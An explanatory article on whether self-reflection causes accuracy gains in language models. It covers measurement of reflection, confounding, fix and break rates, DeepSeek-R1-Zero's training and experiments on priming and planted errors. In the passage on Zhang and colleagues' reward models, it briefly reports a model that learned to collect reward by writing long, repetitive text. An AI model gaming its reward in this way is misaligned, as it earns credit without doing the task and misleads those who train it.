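# Does self-reflection make language models more accurate? Correlation, confounding and cause

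## What counts as reflection, and how it can go with accuracy without causing it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it works through a problem in writing, it sometimes goes back over its own work by checking a sum, rechecking an assumption, or dropping one approach and trying another. Researchers call this self-reflection, or reflection. The models that reflect most are often the most accurate. Reflection may be the cause, but the correlation alone does not establish that. Reflection could also be a by-product of the training that made those models good, a sign that a problem is hard, or just one way of using more computation. The difference matters in practice because whoever runs the model pays for every word of reflection.

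Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Each token a model writes takes another round of computation, which can build on the tokens before it. Writing a longer text therefore uses more computation and lets the model do more work on a problem. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace before it answers.

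A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate example traces, including their reflective passages. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own traces, a program checks each final answer, and training makes traces with correct answers more likely. Reflection is not rewarded directly, but if reflective traces score well, training makes reflection more common, along with anything else those traces contain. Reflection and accuracy rose together in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained with RL and without SFT.

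### Three things called reflection

Suppose the question is how many packs of 12 pens a school must buy to have 150 pens. A model might write this (the trace is invented):

> 150 divided by 12 is 12.5, so the school needs 12 packs. Wait, let me check. 12 packs hold 144 pens, which is 6 too few. So it needs 13 packs. 13 packs hold 156 pens, so 13 is enough.

Candidate answers are answers that appear in a trace before the model gives its final one. This trace contains three of them, first 12, then 13, then 13 again. The passage beginning with "Wait" is corrective reflection, because it changes a wrong candidate answer to a right one. The last sentence is confirmatory reflection, which leaves the answer unchanged.

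People use the word "reflection" for reflective words, for acts of checking, and for a separate procedure that comes after the answer. In the example, the reflective words are "Wait" and "let me check", and the acts of checking are the two multiplications, one of which appears in the last sentence without any reflective word. A trace can also contain the words without a check, as when a model writes "Wait, let me check. Yes, 12 packs" and moves on. The separate procedure is prompted review, in which someone instructs the model to criticise or reconsider an answer it has already given. A person or a piece of software decides when this happens, and the model may be one that never reflects unprompted. A finding about prompted review therefore may not hold for checks that arise inside a trace, and a finding about the word "wait" may not hold for either.

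### How researchers measure reflection, and how each measure errs

The easiest way to measure reflection is to count keywords, but two careful teams using different lists could report very different amounts in the same traces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, searched for 15 words and phrases such as "recheck" and "double-check". They left out "wait" because it often appeared where there was no reflection. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) included "wait" in its list, and that word accounted for about 97.2% of the reflection detected in outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

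Even a strict keyword list can flag text that isn't reflection. Liu and colleagues show a response that includes the instruction to "increase k and check again", which is a step in a search over a number k, not a second thought. Keyword rules can also count one act of reflection several times. *ReflCtrl* (2025) compared a keyword rule with a second model's labels on 1,000 traces and found false positives where a keyword recurred within the same reflective passage. In the pen example, a keyword rule would count "Wait" and "let me check" separately, although they belong to one check, and would miss the final check.

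Models also use different words when they reflect, so a single list applied to many models partly measures their vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found that Llama models tend to use "think again" while Qwen2.5 models tend to use phrases such as "double-check" and "recheck", and they suspect the difference comes from pretraining data. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of models that follow paths through images, needed separate lists, counting "hmm" for one model and bold headings with words like "backtrack" for another.

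A second model acting as judge can recognise a check that uses none of the listed words, but it also makes mistakes. In one response that Liu and colleagues collected, the model looks for the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It tries 496, rejects it, and moves on to 492. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled this reflection, though it is an ordinary search. They combined the judge with the keyword list so that each could filter out the other's false positives, but this also excluded some of the checking without keywords that the judge was meant to find. Judges can also miss reflection. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) compared its judge with human labels on three sets of questions. Human labellers agreed with 95% to 100% of the judge's reflection labels, but the judge found only 61% to 76% of the reflection that people found.

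Judges also work from different instructions. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had a judge label pieces of each trace as "progress" or "review", with review including even restatements of earlier material. The judge agreed with human labels 90% of the time. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning. The last sentence of the pen trace would probably meet the first definition but not the second.

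Another risk is that the label itself depends on whether the answer was right. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), the judge, GPT-4o, saw the correct answer along with the trace. A judge that knows the final answer is right may be more likely to call a revision a self-correction, which would build a correlation with accuracy into the labels. GPT-4o's agreement with three other judge models on self-correction was moderate to substantial, from 0.53 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That shows the label is fairly stable, but it would not reveal a bias that all the judges shared. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* makes correctness part of the definition. It counts a response as "implicit reflection" when the model reaches the right answer after reading flawed reasoning and uses no reflective words, so implicit reflection can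 never accompany a wrong answer.

Extracting candidate answers identifies reflection without relying on its wording. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a model to mark every line of a trace where an answer to the question appears. This requires identifying the quantity the question asks for, but not working out its value. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 candidate answers drawn from 100 traces. A program grades each candidate, which shows whether later text changed a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The method misses any reflection before the first candidate answer. If a model corrects a mistake halfway through a derivation, most people would call that reflection, but this method counts it as ordinary reasoning.

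Measuring the effect of prompted review means comparing the answers before and after it, and errors in reading those answers can distort the comparison. Scoring software has to pick the answer out of free text, and it marks a response wrong if it finds none. If the first response runs out of space before stating its result and the review then states it, the score goes up although the reasoning has not changed. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated such cases from real changes of answer. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were reasonably common, they affected accuracy more than changes between two readable answers did. Review appeared to do harm with prompts that tended to cut responses short, but the same models appeared to gain from it on the same tasks once the prompts were repaired.

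### How a correlation can arise without an effect

Even if reflection is measured perfectly, its link with accuracy may come from a confounder, something that affects both how much a model reflects and how often it is right. Question difficulty is the obvious candidate. Feng and colleagues point out that harder questions may require longer traces and more review while also producing more wrong answers.

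In an invented example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and reflects on 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, whether or not it reflects. Overall, it gets 50% right when it reflects and 80% when it doesn't, so comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that reflection makes it less accurate.

| Questions | With reflection | Right | Without reflection | Right |
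|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 80 | 72 |
| Hard | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 80 |

Reflective traces are right 50% of the time and the others 80%, a 30-point gap even though reflection has no effect here. A real benefit could also be hidden. If reflection added 10 points on both kinds of question, reflective traces would be right 60% of the time, still 20 points behind the others. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group can vanish or reverse in the pooled data.

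Among responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained, Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and right ones 621. They attribute the difference to harder questions needing longer responses. But harder questions do not always lead to more reflection. Kang and colleagues, who count as reflection only what follows the first candidate answer, found more of it on easier mathematics problems than on hard competition problems, and *Self-Verification Dilemma* reports that the frequency of reflection does not reliably track difficulty. The size and even the sign of the bias from difficulty therefore depend on how a study defines reflection.

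Comparing models instead of questions introduces a different confounder, general ability, which usually biases the result the other way, making reflection look helpful. Suppose again that reflection has no effect on accuracy. A weak model reflects on 10 of 100 questions and gets 40% right, while a strong one reflects on 60 of the same 100 and gets 80% right. Across all 200 traces, the reflective ones are right 74% of the time, against 52% for the rest. Real comparisons could have this problem. Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses, against 3% to 15% for comparison models. The reasoning models had further training, which could have both improved their mathematics and changed their style.

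Training data can make reflection go with accuracy even when models don't differ in size or general quality. A collection of worked solutions that includes careful checking probably also includes careful algebra, and a model that imitates the collection picks up both. Its checks would then go with good answers even if deleting the checks didn't change the answers. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models have distinct styles, and that the relation between style and accuracy is not consistent across models. They therefore advise estimating any relation within each model first, then checking whether it recurs in others.

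Comparisons across models tend to show a positive link between reflection and accuracy because ability and training raise both. Harder questions tend to prompt more reflection and lower accuracy, so comparisons across questions tend to show a negative link. Both results can come from the same set of traces, and neither shows what would happen if one model reflected more on one question.

Traces that contain reflection are usually longer, and the extra length may itself improve accuracy, because the model can write down more intermediate results or solve the problem a second time by another route. If so, the reflective passage helped, but not because of the checking in it, and any other use of the same number of tokens might have worked as well. Strictly speaking, the extra computation is not a confounder, since it is part of what reflection adds. It still matters when judging whether checking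 earlier work helps more than, say, starting again.

The hardest case to deal with is confounding by indication. The term comes from medicine, where doctors give a treatment to the patients who seem to need it, so the treatment becomes associated with bad outcomes. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated a treatment that multiplied the odds of death by 0.6 and was given more often to sicker patients. When patients at high risk of death were about twice as likely to get it as patients at low risk, an uncorrected analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.0, which would mean no benefit. When they were more than five times as likely, the odds ratio was 1.6, an apparent harm.

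Nyandwi and colleagues note that a model may correct itself more because it made an earlier mistake. For example, a model might attempt the same question 100 times. In 60 attempts, it runs into no problems, doesn't reflect, and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40, it runs into a contradiction and reconsiders, which raises its accuracy in those attempts to 40%, from the 10% it would have been otherwise. Reflection helped, yet the attempts with reflection are still much less accurate than those without it. Question difficulty can't explain this gap, because every attempt was at the same question.

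Neither statistical adjustment nor more data solves this problem. Adjusting for how much trouble the attempt was in requires a good measure of trouble. With a severity score of middling accuracy, Sjoding and colleagues found that about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients reported significant harm from a treatment that did nothing, even under the milder bias. In studies of 10,000 patients, false findings of harm rose faster as the score became less accurate, and reached 100%. Larger samples, including larger samples of traces, make a biased estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

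The dependence can also make reflection look more helpful than it is. A model on the right track may reach an answer early enough to check it, while a confused attempt runs out of space first. Checking would then accompany correct answers without causing them, a possibility Nyandwi and colleagues raise for the behaviours they measured. Yan, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReBeCA* that when a model is prompted to review its work over several rounds, what it writes in one round shapes what it writes in the next. They argue that a feature of the early feedback can therefore correlate with the final result merely because both depend on something else in the exchange.

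### Fix rate and break rate

Whatever sets reflection off, its net result depends on two numbers. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that reflection makes right. The break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If p is accuracy before reflection, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × fix rate − p × break rate.

The formula just counts the answers reflection fixes and breaks, so it holds exactly for any set of answers scored before and after. With a fix rate of 15%, a break rate of 5% and p = 60%, reflection fixes 6 of the 40 wrong answers in every 100 and breaks 3 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises by 3 points. At p = 90%, it fixes on average 1.5 of the 10 wrong answers and breaks 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls by 3 points. The two effects cancel at p = 75%, so the same behaviour helps on questions hard enough to keep the model's initial accuracy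 below that level and hurts on easier ones.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives an equivalent break-even condition: the fix rate must exceed the break rate multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a procedure that breaks more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

Counts from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much p, the accuracy before review, matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got 17.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right at the first attempt. Prompted review corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, which raised accuracy by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on yes-or-no reading questions. Review again corrected 35.0% of the wrong answers and made only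 5.4% of the right ones wrong, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because there were far fewer wrong answers to correct. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, shows the same pattern across levels of difficulty. Review improved 233 answers and worsened 342, and it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones.

Accuracy before and after review is not enough to calculate the two rates. Reitich gives a published example in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work. The review may have fixed none of the nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen. Finding out which happened requires a record of each answer before and after. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated keeping right answers from correcting wrong ones for this kind of analysis. The same arithmetic applies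 within a trace if p is the accuracy of the first candidate answer. Reitich stresses that the rates depend on the task and procedure and are not fixed properties of a model.

The formula doesn't show why answers changed. A model that ignored its first answer and tried the question again would also correct some mistakes and replace some right answers with wrong ones.

### Four kinds of test

In a within-question comparison, researchers collect many traces by one model on one question and check whether the reflective ones are right more often. Because the model and question are fixed, question difficulty, general ability and training data cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Confounding by indication can still explain it, as in the example of the forty troubled attempts above, and so can trace length.

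Adding reflection avoids confounding by indication, because the experimenter chooses when it happens, regardless of how the attempt is going. The experimenter might append "Wait" to a trace that was about to end, or ask for a review of every answer. This is an intervention, an experiment that changes reflection instead of only observing it. Its weaknesses are that reflection on command may differ from reflection triggered by a contradiction, and that adding reflection also adds tokens.

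Experimenters can test whether a model needs reflection by removing it, for example by forbidding the word "wait" or cutting the trace off after the first candidate answer. If accuracy holds, the missing text contributed little to accuracy on those questions. But a model that can't use one word may still check its work using others, and a drop in accuracy may come from the lost tokens or from forcing the model into text unlike anything in its training.

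An equal-token baseline tests whether the extra tokens alone could explain the gain from reflection. It lets another method generate as many tokens as reflection used, for instance by having the model answer the question several times from scratch and taking the most common answer. If that method does as well, extra computation is enough to explain the gain. If reflection still does better, going back over earlier work contributed something that fresh attempts did not.

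## Reflection and accuracy rising together in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training

The best-known case of reflection and accuracy rising together comes from a single training run, that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this model and another reasoning model, R1, in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

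The team made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded answers for reaching the correct final result and for keeping the reasoning and the result in separate marked sections.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others to the same question. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

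A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

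Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final accuracy as 71.0%, the figure in the first version of the R1 preprint. Three people chose ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the team found that the model came to use them five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

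The team illustrated the change with an answer from partway through training. Solving an equation with nested square roots, the model squares both sides, arrives at a fourth-degree equation, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The published excerpt stops before the final answer, so readers can't tell whether the second attempt went better. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after peer review, but the paper kept the "aha moment".

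Many readers concluded that RL had taught the model to reflect and that reflection had made it accurate. Guo and colleagues themselves credit reflection with improving the model, writing that reflection and the exploration of alternatives increased, "substantially boosting its performance". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) repeats the claim that RL taught R1-Zero to reflect, describing reflection as something that emerged without explicit instruction.

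### Why two rising curves cannot settle the cause

The number of reflective words may have risen partly because R1-Zero's answers got longer. On questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's right answers averaged 4,965 characters and its wrong ones 8,206, both about eight times the base model's averages. DeepSeek's list of reflective words includes "but" and "however", and a model that wrote eight times as much in the same style would use those words about eight times as often per answer. Length alone doesn't explain "wait" well, though, because that word went from nearly absent to common late in the run.

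The team also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both accuracy and answer length to this change, which makes it a known common cause of the two. A higher limit lets the model finish problems on which it would have run out of space, and it leaves more room for reflection. The spikes in "wait" occur in roughly the same period.

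Even without such a change, any two quantities that rise steadily through a run will correlate. Suppose that at five checkpoints a model's accuracy is 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, while its answers contain on average 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 reflective passages. These numbers correlate perfectly, but they could arise in several ways. Reflection could have produced the whole improvement, or training could have improved the model's algebra and separately made it wordier. Better algebra could also have let the model reach an answer sooner, leaving space to check it. Measuring at 500 checkpoints would not distinguish these explanations, since all of them would come from the same run.

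Reflection and accuracy also rose together in later RL training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a model with conditional reward modeling, in which a second model estimates the chance that each reasoning step is the first to go wrong. Phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more frequent per 1,000 tokens as accuracy on MATH questions rose. With two other reward models, reflection stayed almost flat and accuracy collapsed.

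That contrast between runs looks more informative than one pair of curves, but the runs differed in more than reflection. Under the other two reward models, the trained model learned to collect reward by writing long, repetitive text. Repetition would ruin accuracy and also make reflective phrases a smaller share of the text, so the quality of the reward could explain the differences in both accuracy and reflection.

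The way RL updates a model favours the causal reading. A model samples its words partly at random, so from the same point in a trace it will sometimes stop to check its work and sometimes carry on. Averaged over enough samples, an ideal update makes checking more likely only if it earned more reward than carrying on. If reflection kept increasing over thousands of updates, it was presumably useful.

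Real updates are less selective. With 16 answers per question and equal credit for every token in an answer, training can reinforce useless passages by chance, and strengthening one useful passage may also strengthen others that resemble it. The update rule can also favour length even when it doesn't help. The form of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalised by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division and a second adjustment in training a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and it stayed about as accurate. They did not repeat R1-Zero's training, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

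### Where the reflection came from

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions with the prompt used for R1-Zero. Before any RL, the model wrote passages such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and "Let's check if we made an error". Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected, and *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* found signs of reflection in models that were only partly pretrained. RL therefore increased a behavior that R1-Zero's base model already had.

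In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked where models' use of the word "wait" comes from. They had 120 models and intermediate training checkpoints answer 500 MATH questions, and counted how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens. They treated the word as nearly absent if its rate was below 0.05. The table gives some of their comparisons.

| Starting model | Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
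|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 21.4% | 75.8% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% | 79.0% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 35.8% | 89.5% | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, pretrained | Mid-training | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.04 | 4.03 |
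| OLMo-3 7B, final base model | RL | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |

Eighteen of the RL runs started from base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero used it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. Some of the largest gains partly reflect a better fit with the prompt, because a base model can score very badly with an unfamiliar prompt. That is why Qwen2.5-32B has two starting accuracies in the table.

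The exception was a run on Qwen3-4B, where the trained model used "wait" mostly to begin real self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned the word from its pretraining data but rarely used it.

Models usually picked up the word "wait" from training data. OLMo-3, whose intermediate versions are public, hardly used it after pretraining but used it about 100 times as often after mid-training, a further stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Of 14 models whose base versions didn't use the word, 13 began using it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces.

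Whether RL raises or lowers the rate of a word the model already uses depends on the recipe. The published RL recipe for OLMo-3 more than doubled the rate of "wait". Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same base model. After 400 steps, the rate was 0.81 times its starting level under their recipe and 1.58 times under the published one. If RL simply selected whatever helped, two recipes that both reward right answers should have moved the rate in the same direction.

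They also deliberately trained a small Qwen mathematics model to use "wait", by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with the word. This brought the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the word no longer appeared in a sample of about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had been hitting the length limit, so RL might have removed the word just by shortening them, but the word also disappeared when the limit was much higher. The experiment shows that a model can become more accurate while it stops using "wait". It is weaker evidence about checking, because a model trained to open sentences with "wait" may use the word without any real doubt.

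In OLMo-3, "wait" did carry information about whether the solution so far contained an error. Kou and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and looked for "wait" in the next two sentences. Before RL, it appeared after 47.1% of the beginnings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After RL, it appeared after 73.7% and 25.4%. RL raised the rate much more after errors, as one would expect if "wait" introduced useful checks, although the test did not measure whether the model then fixed the error. The result is also direct evidence of confounding by indication, because "wait" appears more often in traces that have already gone wrong.

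### Whether R1-Zero's reflective answers were more accurate

Liu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the trained R1-Zero's answers with and without reflection. They picked the MATH questions on which at least one of eight answers contained reflection, and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Question difficulty can't have produced this result, because they compared answers to the same question.

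This is weak evidence against a benefit. The reflective answers did better on slightly more than half of the questions, but if reflection made no difference, they would still do better on about half by chance, or on fewer if some questions were tied. Counting questions also ignores the size of each difference. If only 5 of 100 answers to a question contain reflection, one lucky answer changes that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. And if R1-Zero reflects mostly when an attempt is going badly, as OLMo-3 tended to, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

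Liu and colleagues add that reflection might help during training by leading the model to explore more approaches. Comparing the trained model's answers with and without reflection can't show this benefit, because it would already be present in both.

### Adding reflection before RL

The best evidence that reflection helps during training comes from an experiment that introduced it deliberately. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) started from a puzzling difference between two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with the same RL procedure on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about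 60% and Llama only about 30%.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled four behaviours in Qwen's and Llama's answers. Verification and backtracking (abandoning a failing approach) are forms of reflection, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target are forms of planning. Before RL began, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. This is only a correlation, because the two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviours while keeping the model the same.

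They "primed" Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours, then ran RL as before. Primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every priming example ended in a wrong answer, so the improvement did not depend on seeing correct solutions. Two control sets had reasoning traces that were either empty or filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. Llama primed on these reached only about 30% to 35% accuracy, which suggests that the extra length did not cause the improvement either.

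When the priming examples showed all four behaviours, verification and backtracking became more frequent during RL, while the two planning behaviours became less frequent. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the four behaviours causally affect how much a model improves under RL.

The experiment is better evidence for that conclusion than any pair of training curves could be, because the researchers decided which model would reflect. It doesn't show which part of the examples mattered. The placeholder traces contain no reasoning, so comparing against them can't separate the effect of backtracking from the effect of seeing arithmetic written out and several combinations tried. Every behavioural set also included backtracking, so the researchers did not test the other behaviours without it.

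A second experiment deals with part of this problem. Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into those that showed the behaviours and those that showed almost none. They used a Qwen model to rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format, then further pretrained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After RL on Countdown, the version trained on the behaviour-rich documents performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. Both groups contained mathematical reasoning, so mathematics and format alone can't explain the gap. The groups might still have differed in other ways, since pages whose writers check their work may also explain it more fully.

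Countdown is also unusually favourable to reflection. A player mostly tries combinations and checks each result against the target, so verification and backtracking are nearly the whole method. On broader mathematics, Liu and colleagues improved the same Llama model's response to RL without selecting for reflection. RL alone raised its average on five benchmarks from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pretraining on FineMath, another collection of mathematical text, RL raised it from 6.0% to 14.8%. After still more pretraining on mathematical questions and answers, RL raised it from 0.1% to 20.7%. Reflection may be one of several things that prepare a model to learn from RL.

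In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with RL on about 8,000 mathematics problems each and used GPT-4o to label a similar set of behaviours in their answers. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%, and average benchmark accuracy rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. Evidently, a model can improve through RL without reflecting often beforehand, though RL may have reinforced rare instances of reflection.

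Two Qwen models became more accurate while their behaviour counts, already high at the start, barely changed. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 55.2% and Qwen-2.5-32B's from 45.9% to 61.9%. If the counts are right, more frequent reflection can't explain these gains. They might still come from better reflection, or from reflection applied to better algebra.

These results depend on the judge's reliability. Kou and colleagues checked two judge models against human labels on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. By one judge's labels, revisions fell during RL from 26.0% to 12.9%, but by the human labels they rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. That judge greatly overcounted revisions in the base model. A similar error by GPT-4o could have hidden a real increase in the Qwen models, but it could not easily have produced the increase in Mistral, where GPT-4o detected almost no reflection to begin with.

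Mistral also shows that a model can check its work without saying "wait". Zeng and colleagues found frequent verification and backtracking in the RL-trained version, which almost never uses the word, as the table above shows. In an example they publish, the model substitutes a solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and writes "let's try another possibility". Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar late in Qwen's training on Countdown, when the model stopped announcing that a result was too high and just tried the next combination. The many RL runs that raised accuracy without "wait" therefore show that the word is unnecessary, but some of those models may have been checking their work.

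Zeng and colleagues also reduced reflection, by fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before RL. Accuracy started higher, but during RL it levelled off below what the model reached without fine-tuning, and verification and backtracking stayed less common. Both shortfalls were larger after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100. This fits the view that reflection helps a model learn from RL. It also fits the explanation Zeng and colleagues prefer, that imitating short solutions narrows the range of approaches a model tries, which would limit both accuracy and reflection.

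## Planted mistakes and the word "Wait" in partly trained models

Because base models already reflect, researchers can study reflection in models that have had no RL. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, researchers at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. OLMo-2 comes in versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The checkpoints had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens.

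Models rarely get a clear chance to correct themselves on ordinary questions, so the researchers planted mistakes. They put a question and a wrong solution in the prompt, added "Wait,", and let the model continue. They counted the model as having overcome the mistake if its final answer was right.

### How the researchers planted the mistakes

In one question, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic for three hours at $50 an hour. The planted solution correctly works out $80 for the radiator and $150 for the labour, but gives the total as $80. After the word "Wait," a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote that 80 was not the answer and that it had forgotten the mechanic, then gave the correct total of $230.

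This question comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers made the planted solutions with the language model DeepSeek-V3, which turned each correct solution into a short program, changed the program, and translated it back into prose. It made seven kinds of change, such as altering the starting number, changing the last calculation or leaving out a step. Applying all seven to 1,319 problems gave 9,233 solutions, and the researchers discarded 163 whose final answer had not changed.

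They built six datasets in all. GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, so the two overlap heavily. Two come from CruxEval. In one, the model predicts the output of a short program, and in the other, it predicts an input that would produce a given output. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a mixture of reasoning puzzles. The TriviaQA version contains a wrong answer and a passage on a similar subject that lacks the right answer, but no faulty reasoning.

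The researchers call it situational reflection when a model responds to wrong text from another source, and self-reflection when it responds to its own. For the self-reflection tests, they added "Wait," to each checkpoint's wrong answers to the original questions. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, they kept only those that every checkpoint of a given model size had answered wrongly. For GSM8K, this left 140 questions for the smallest size and 68 for the largest.

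In this study, explicit reflection is text that recognises and addresses a mistake. Any right answer without such text counts as implicit reflection, even if the model ignored the planted solution and solved the problem from scratch, so only the explicit kind is reflection in the usual sense. Explicit reflection doesn't guarantee a right answer. One 32-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote that the program in the question was not correct, then repeated the planted wrong output.

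### Results across pretraining

The researchers estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and correlated its logarithm with accuracy and with the rate of explicit reflection. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Dataset | Planted errors: accuracy | Planted errors: explicit reflection | Own errors: accuracy | Own errors: explicit reflection |
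|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, predicting inputs | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predicting outputs | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

With planted errors, accuracy and explicit reflection both rose with training. On the two mathematics sets, correct answers without explicit reflection showed no trend (correlations of 0.01 and −0.01), so the improvement came from answers where the model said something was wrong. This is still a correlation, and it has the same weakness as R1-Zero's training curves. More pretraining also makes a model better at arithmetic, which would help it both notice a missing $150 and add it.

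The researchers also report at least one recovery from a planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. This standard is easy to meet, since a single right answer among GSM8K's 9,070 solutions with planted errors would be enough.

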